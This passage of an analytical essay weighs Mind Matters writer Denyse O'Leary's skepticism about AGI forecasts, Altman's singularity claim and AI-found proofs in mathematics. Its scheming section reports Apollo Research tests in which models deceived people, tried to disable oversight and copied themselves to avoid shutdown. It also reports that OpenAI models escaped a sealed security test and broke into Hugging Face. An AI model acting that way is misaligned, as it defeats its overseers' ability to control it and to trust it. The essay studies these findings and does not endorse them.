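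None of this shows that the new dates are right. Forecasters were also excited in the 1960s, and if O'Leary is right about upswings, predicted dates should move earlier during a boom. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than when it asked about every task, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The 2047 date is therefore a much less reliable summary of the experts' view than it sounds.

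The Turing test offers a firmer check. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time.

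This short test is a success for Kurzweil, four years early, although his bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews. But he had also told COSM that a machine able to pass would be far beyond humans, and GPT-4.5 was not.

The skeptics around O'Leary have made forecasts of their own. In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, an unsigned report on a 2020 podcast, the technology writer George Gilder says AI is on the verge of an "Indian summer", the warm spell before winter. Marks says there is not much talk of AGI any more. Within three years, chatbots had made AGI an everyday topic, so if missed predictions count against Simon and Minsky, they should count against Gilder too.

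### Commercial motives and the AI bubble

Writing under her own name, O'Leary describes the search for robots that care about people as fueled by "half-acknowledged hype". In another article, summarized in her archive at Mind Matters, she reports that some companies have secretly used human workers to do what they advertised as AI, partly because they had promised investors more technology than they could deliver. This is a concrete example of commercial pressure leading to a false claim, but the claim is about current products, not when AGI will arrive.

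The broader accusation appears mostly in unsigned items. Mind Matters' *AI Is Impacting Our Culture* (2025) claims that most talk of machines that think like people "is written for potential investors in Silicon Valley stock". People unconnected to the site have made similar complaints. Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers regard company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing spin. An essayist in Communications of the ACM observes that such claims push up stock prices and startup valuations. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that inflated promises have brought AGI unprecedented investment and political attention even though it lacks a clear definition.

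The motive to exaggerate is real, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. A mining company has every reason to announce that it has found gold, and sometimes the announcement is true. The motive makes the announcement poor evidence, so a sensible investor ignores it and looks at the samples. Forecasters can also be wrong without that motive, since Simon and Minsky were university researchers and their predictions were off by decades.

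It is also unclear how much of the hype is deliberate. Another unsigned item, Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, approves of an essay in which the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because the enthusiasts wholeheartedly believe in it. If they do, they may be deluded, but they aren't simply running a sales campaign.

A reader can allow for the motive by setting aside company leaders' forecasts and looking at those of people with less to gain. Academic researchers also benefit from interest in AI, but few of them have a company to sell. The researchers' date of 2047 and Metaculus's 2033 are later than many executives' dates, but both fall within the lifetimes of most people now alive. A few experts are far more skeptical. *The Ghost in the Goalpost* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as expecting no AGI for another 300 years. Discounting the executives'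 forecasts therefore supports later dates and wider uncertainty, but does not by itself support O'Leary's view that AGI will never come.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives her more support. According to Machine Learning Times, 76% of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, forecasts that rely on bigger versions of today's systems are unlikely to come true. But the question was about method, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to succeed by 2040.

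Mind Matters has also repeatedly warned of a financial bubble, again in unsigned items. In August 2024, Mind Matters' *Why the Artificial Intelligence Bubble May Be About To Burst* (2024) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought a deflation seemed "imminent". That November, Mind Matters' *Another Warning That the AI Bubble Is Near Bursting* (2024) quoted him again, and a note added later reads "Let's see what happens in 2025". Mind Matters' *Warning signs that the AI bubble is due to collapse* (2025) followed in August 2025. By then the collapse had been described as near for a year and, like AGI, had not arrived.

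A crash would not settle the matter anyway, because investors can pay far too much for a technology that works, particularly if they are wrong about which companies will profit from it. The last of these items compares AI with the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000 and ruined many investors, but the internet still went on to change commerce, news and social life.

### Altman's claim that the Singularity has begun

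On July 25, 2026, Altman told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They use Vinge's 1993 account, in which machines surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens.

Riemer and Peter mainly object that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and using the model does not change them. Shortly before Altman spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter point out that the models learned nothing from the break-in and that people would have to start another training run to improve them.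 They accept that AI helps by generating training data and writing code, but say it always does so within a process that humans began.

This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a program rewriting itself overnight, but a weaker one to Good, whose machine only has to design a better machine. A model with fixed weights could do that, and if it did nearly all the work, it would matter little that a person had started it. The important questions are how much of the design work AI does and whether each generation speeds up the next. Altman's remark includes no figures on either.

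Riemer and Peter also reject the idea of a single scale on which machines could overtake people. The forecasters' definition of superintelligence doesn't require such a scale. But Riemer and Peter add that AI is still hopeless at some things any child can do, which is evidence against the claim that machines have surpassed people in general.

Whether Altman is right depends heavily on which Singularity he means. He is wrong in Kurzweil's sense, because people have not merged with their computers. He is also wrong in Vinge's sense if humans still direct the training. He could mean only that accelerating improvement has begun. That might be true, but the early part of an intelligence explosion looks much like ordinary fast progress, and only later events could show which it was.

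Altman's changing statements are a reason not to rely on his word. Mind Matters reported that in August 2025, after the troubled launch of GPT-5, Marcus described him as playing down AGI and saying that nobody really knew what it was. Less than a year later, Altman was announcing the Singularity. O'Leary's distrust of the forecasters is easier to justify in his case than in that of Kurzweil, who has given the same date for 27 years.

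## Her claim that chatbots face a hard limit

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, O'Leary doubted deep learning, the technology behind chatbots. Deep learning trains a large network of simple units by adjusting the connections between them until its answers improve. Her Mind Matters article *Deep Learning won’t solve AI* cited Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo. Hassabis called deep learning hugely useful but "definitely not enough to solve AI", and guessed that general intelligence would need another six to twelve breakthroughs. The article has no byline, but O'Leary's author archive lists it.

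The headline makes this sound more final than it was. Hassabis expected deep learning to be one component of the answer, and a list of missing breakthroughs is compatible with success in ten years or in a hundred. The article then refers readers to Eric Holloway's piece "Artificial intelligence is impossible", a much stronger claim than anything Hassabis said.

O'Leary adds her own prediction that Hassabis's team might struggle with language. Language has deliberately fuzzy boundaries that people keep renegotiating, and she thinks reading it correctly often takes emotional intelligence. This was a sensible guess in 2018, when Hassabis admitted that AlphaGo understood no language. The prediction fared badly, because handling vague and idiomatic language was one of the first things chatbots did well, whether or not they understand it.

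### What the limit might be

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a stream of antisemitic stereotypes and praised Hitler, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts. In the summary of her article that month, "Grok as Hitler II?", O'Leary complains that boosters portray chatbots as magic when the realities that restrict their usefulness are "probably a hard limit".

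Grok is a poor example of a hard limit. Its outburst came after xAI changed its instructions, which supports O'Leary's view that people are responsible for what chatbots produce. But developers can usually fix a fault of this kind by editing the instructions again.

Her summary doesn't name the realities she has in mind, but her colleagues are more specific. *AI Going MAD?* (2024), bylined "Mind Matters News", uses the same phrase for AI's inability to generate anything new, and concludes that "Computation is not creativity." An unsigned summary on Mind Matters' AGI page, which runs into spring 2026, describes AI as "bound by the inputs we give it". O'Leary similarly remarked in 2019 that machines merely reflect the data people feed them. She therefore most likely means that a chatbot can produce nothing of value that people have not already put into it.

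O'Leary proposes no test of this claim, and she does not seem to have repeated or revised it in 2026. If a chatbot correctly answered a question that nobody had ever answered, that would count heavily against her, especially if the answer contradicted what most experts had written. She may also mean something milder, that chatbots will always be too unreliable to work without supervision. An error rate that stayed high however much data and computing power their makers added would be evidence for that.

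The site's main evidence for its version of the limit is model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. In one experiment it describes, researchers had a model complete a sentence about cooking a Thanksgiving turkey. The first completion was normal, but by the fourth round the model was repeating a phrase about not knowing what to do with your life.

This happens partly because of sampling. Suppose one sentence in a hundred in the training text is about some rare subject, and a model writes a hundred new sentences, each with a 1% chance of being about that subject. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the next model, trained only on those sentences, could never learn about it. Over many rounds, more and more of the original variety disappears.

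This kind of collapse depends on each model learning from the previous one's output with too little fresh material. Researchers interviewed in *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, point out that machine-written text on the internet mostly mixes with human text instead of replacing it. A model can also improve by training on its own output if there is a reliable way to check it. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, kept improving by learning only from its own games. Model collapse is a real engineering problem, but it doesn't show that a model can never produce anything new.

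Expert opinion in early 2025 gave O'Leary better support. Most researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) adds that transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, have many limitations. But a chatbot could discover things that nobody knew without ever reaching AGI, so the survey supports a limit on breadth more than one on originality. The respondents were also judging the methods of early 2025, and developers have had nearly two years to add to them.

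### A result that nobody had written down

The clearest test of originality so far concerns matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The standard method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

A large grid can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid whose four entries are smaller grids, so the saving of one multiplication repeats at every level. Each time the grid doubles in width, the work grows about sevenfold instead of eightfold. For a grid with n rows and n columns, this reduces the work from about n³ steps to about n^2.81. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, researchers lowered the exponent to just above 2.37 over the following decades. Many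 expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which would make multiplying two grids hardly more work than writing out their entries.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, that one of its internal models had found. On November 24 it added a proof that no method can do better. Doubling the matrices' width therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, and the hoped-for factor of 4 is impossible. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof, which a computer has partly checked, contradicts a long-standing conjecture.

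If the model could only look up and reassemble what people had written about the exponent, it would have found a record of 2.37 and a popular conjecture of 2. The record was not the best possible and the conjecture was wrong, so retrieval alone would not have produced the answer. People can also check the method themselves, because the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote it up with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

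On the way to the November paper's main result, the model also proved a new lower bound for a different problem, deciding whether the items in a list are all distinct. Earlier bounds of this kind for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, grew only in proportion to the length of the list, but this one grows faster. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed the new bound until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. That makes it hard to credit the result to the programmers.

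O'Leary could reply that the model only recombined techniques it had learned from human mathematics. That is probably true of much of the proof, but human mathematicians also combine what they learned from their predecessors. A definition of "new" that excludes this result would also exclude most of what mathematicians publish.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

People had a larger part in the most famous result of the year. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a very tight bound on how far the estimate can differ from the true count.

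The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. O'Leary could fairly call this joint work, but a suggestion that helped complete a proof people had sought for 167 years was not in the training data.

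O'Leary once asked Peter Atkins how anyone would know that a machine had understood the universe. A similar question arises here, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing much about why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians are also still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so the problem may not have been beyond people.

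OpenAI had released another major proof on October 26. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it in November. The proof goes beyond earlier human work, which a limit on originality should have prevented, though O'Leary could fairly point out that it also builds on that work.

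### What still favors her

All these successes come from mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, as it can in Go. Computers can't check most human work this way. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

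This is the best current argument for a limit of some kind, though even a growing gap between abilities wouldn't mean that the weaker ones had stopped improving. If mathematical ability doubles while the ability to plan weddings rises by a tenth, the gap widens even though both have improved. Faster progress in mathematics than in practical planning would also fit poorly with O'Leary's wider philosophy, which holds that abstract thought is the ability matter cannot produce.

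Chatbots' unreliability also supports her case. A Mind Matters contributor who tested popular chatbots on student exercise questions reports that a chatbot may answer a question one way and contradict itself seconds later. A human expert who did that would soon lose the trust of colleagues, and O'Leary has good reason to object when boosters ignore such contradictions.

It is less clear that bluffing is a hard limit. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, Artificial Analysis (October 2026) put the bluffing rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate can reflect caution, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Still, such large differences suggest that bluffing depends heavily on how developers train a model, rather than on a barrier all chatbots share.

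### Whether chatbots can scheme

An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend. In Mind Matters' *Can Chatbots Really Scheme Against Us?* (2025), O'Leary discusses a 2024 paper from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception. The paper reported that several leading models would deceive people or try to disable oversight in test scenarios. On whether a chatbot can really scheme, O'Leary answers "No". She compares the idea of chatbots scheming to that of space aliens spying on us, because we can explain what we see without either. She attributes the chatbot's behavior to the efforts of "programmers, crowdworkers, and grunts".

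O'Leary offers an explanation for the behavior, so she accepts that it happened, and her "no" seems to deny only that there is an intention behind it. Most of her article follows a conversation between ChatGPT and an unnamed industry professional, who suspects that the models are imitating the scheming in science fiction and human history. ChatGPT eventually agrees that it can reproduce scheming without having any goals. This is weak evidence, as O'Leary half admits when she remarks that someone seems to have tweaked and edited the replies. Even if the models are only imitating, the deception still occurs and can do the same damage.

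Her article the next day, *An Evil Chatbot Clones Itself… Sci-fi or Real Life Threat?* (Mind Matters, 2025), moves closer to denying the behavior. In it, the writer Eugenio Darbesio accepts that a program could copy itself to another server if its developers had arranged it, but he calls it absurd that a program might decide to do so, and succeed, without instructions or anyone's knowledge. O'Leary agrees that developers who had arranged the copying could not say the chatbot had done it entirely on its own. Darbesio was right that the job is difficult, but OpenAI models escaped a sealed security test in 2026, so it is risky to assume that a program will stay within its developers' plans.

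O'Leary has a stronger case about where the goals come from. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has told audiences that a chatbot in one of Apollo's tests copied itself because it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined the transcripts and found that a person had told the model to achieve a particular goal at all costs. Hinton's claim about what the chatbot wanted therefore goes beyond the evidence. But the quoted instruction supplied only the goal, and safety researchers are worried about the model's choice of deceptive means.

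Apollo's paper, as Mind Matters quotes it, offers evidence that this choice was not accidental. The models explicitly discussed the deceptive strategies in their written reasoning. After scheming, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

Whether an inner life lies behind such reasoning matters less for safety than O'Leary's question implies, and less than why models scheme. If they scheme only because their training text describes scheming, developers might fix it by changing that text. But if they scheme because deception is often useful for reaching a goal, models that plan better may scheme more, whether or not they have an inner life.

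### How much AI research AI now does

If chatbots could produce nothing new, they could not contribute much to an intelligence explosion. But they do now help with AI development. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 3*, the futurist John Smart cites OpenAI's confirmation in February 2026 that a version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had done successful debugging. Debugging is useful, but this example shows little about how much faster research is going.

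Automating a large share of research can speed it up only modestly. If AI instantly did half of the steps in a research project, the project would still take half as long as before, because people would have to do the rest. If AI did 90% of the steps, the project would go at most ten times as fast. An intelligence explosion requires the remaining human steps to shrink toward nothing, without experiments or the supply of chips becoming the new bottleneck. Nobody has published figures that settle either point. Williams thinks the skill behind the Riemann proof may resemble what it takes to improve AI models, but he says nobody knows for sure.

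The matrix result is the kind of step I. J. Good had in mind, since an AI found a better method for multiplying matrices, the operation on which AI systems spend most of their computing. But the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get very large. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 steps, for example, it would take fewer steps than the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. The November paper also proves that no method can have an exponent lower than 9/4, so neither humans nor machines will be able to improve the exponent further.
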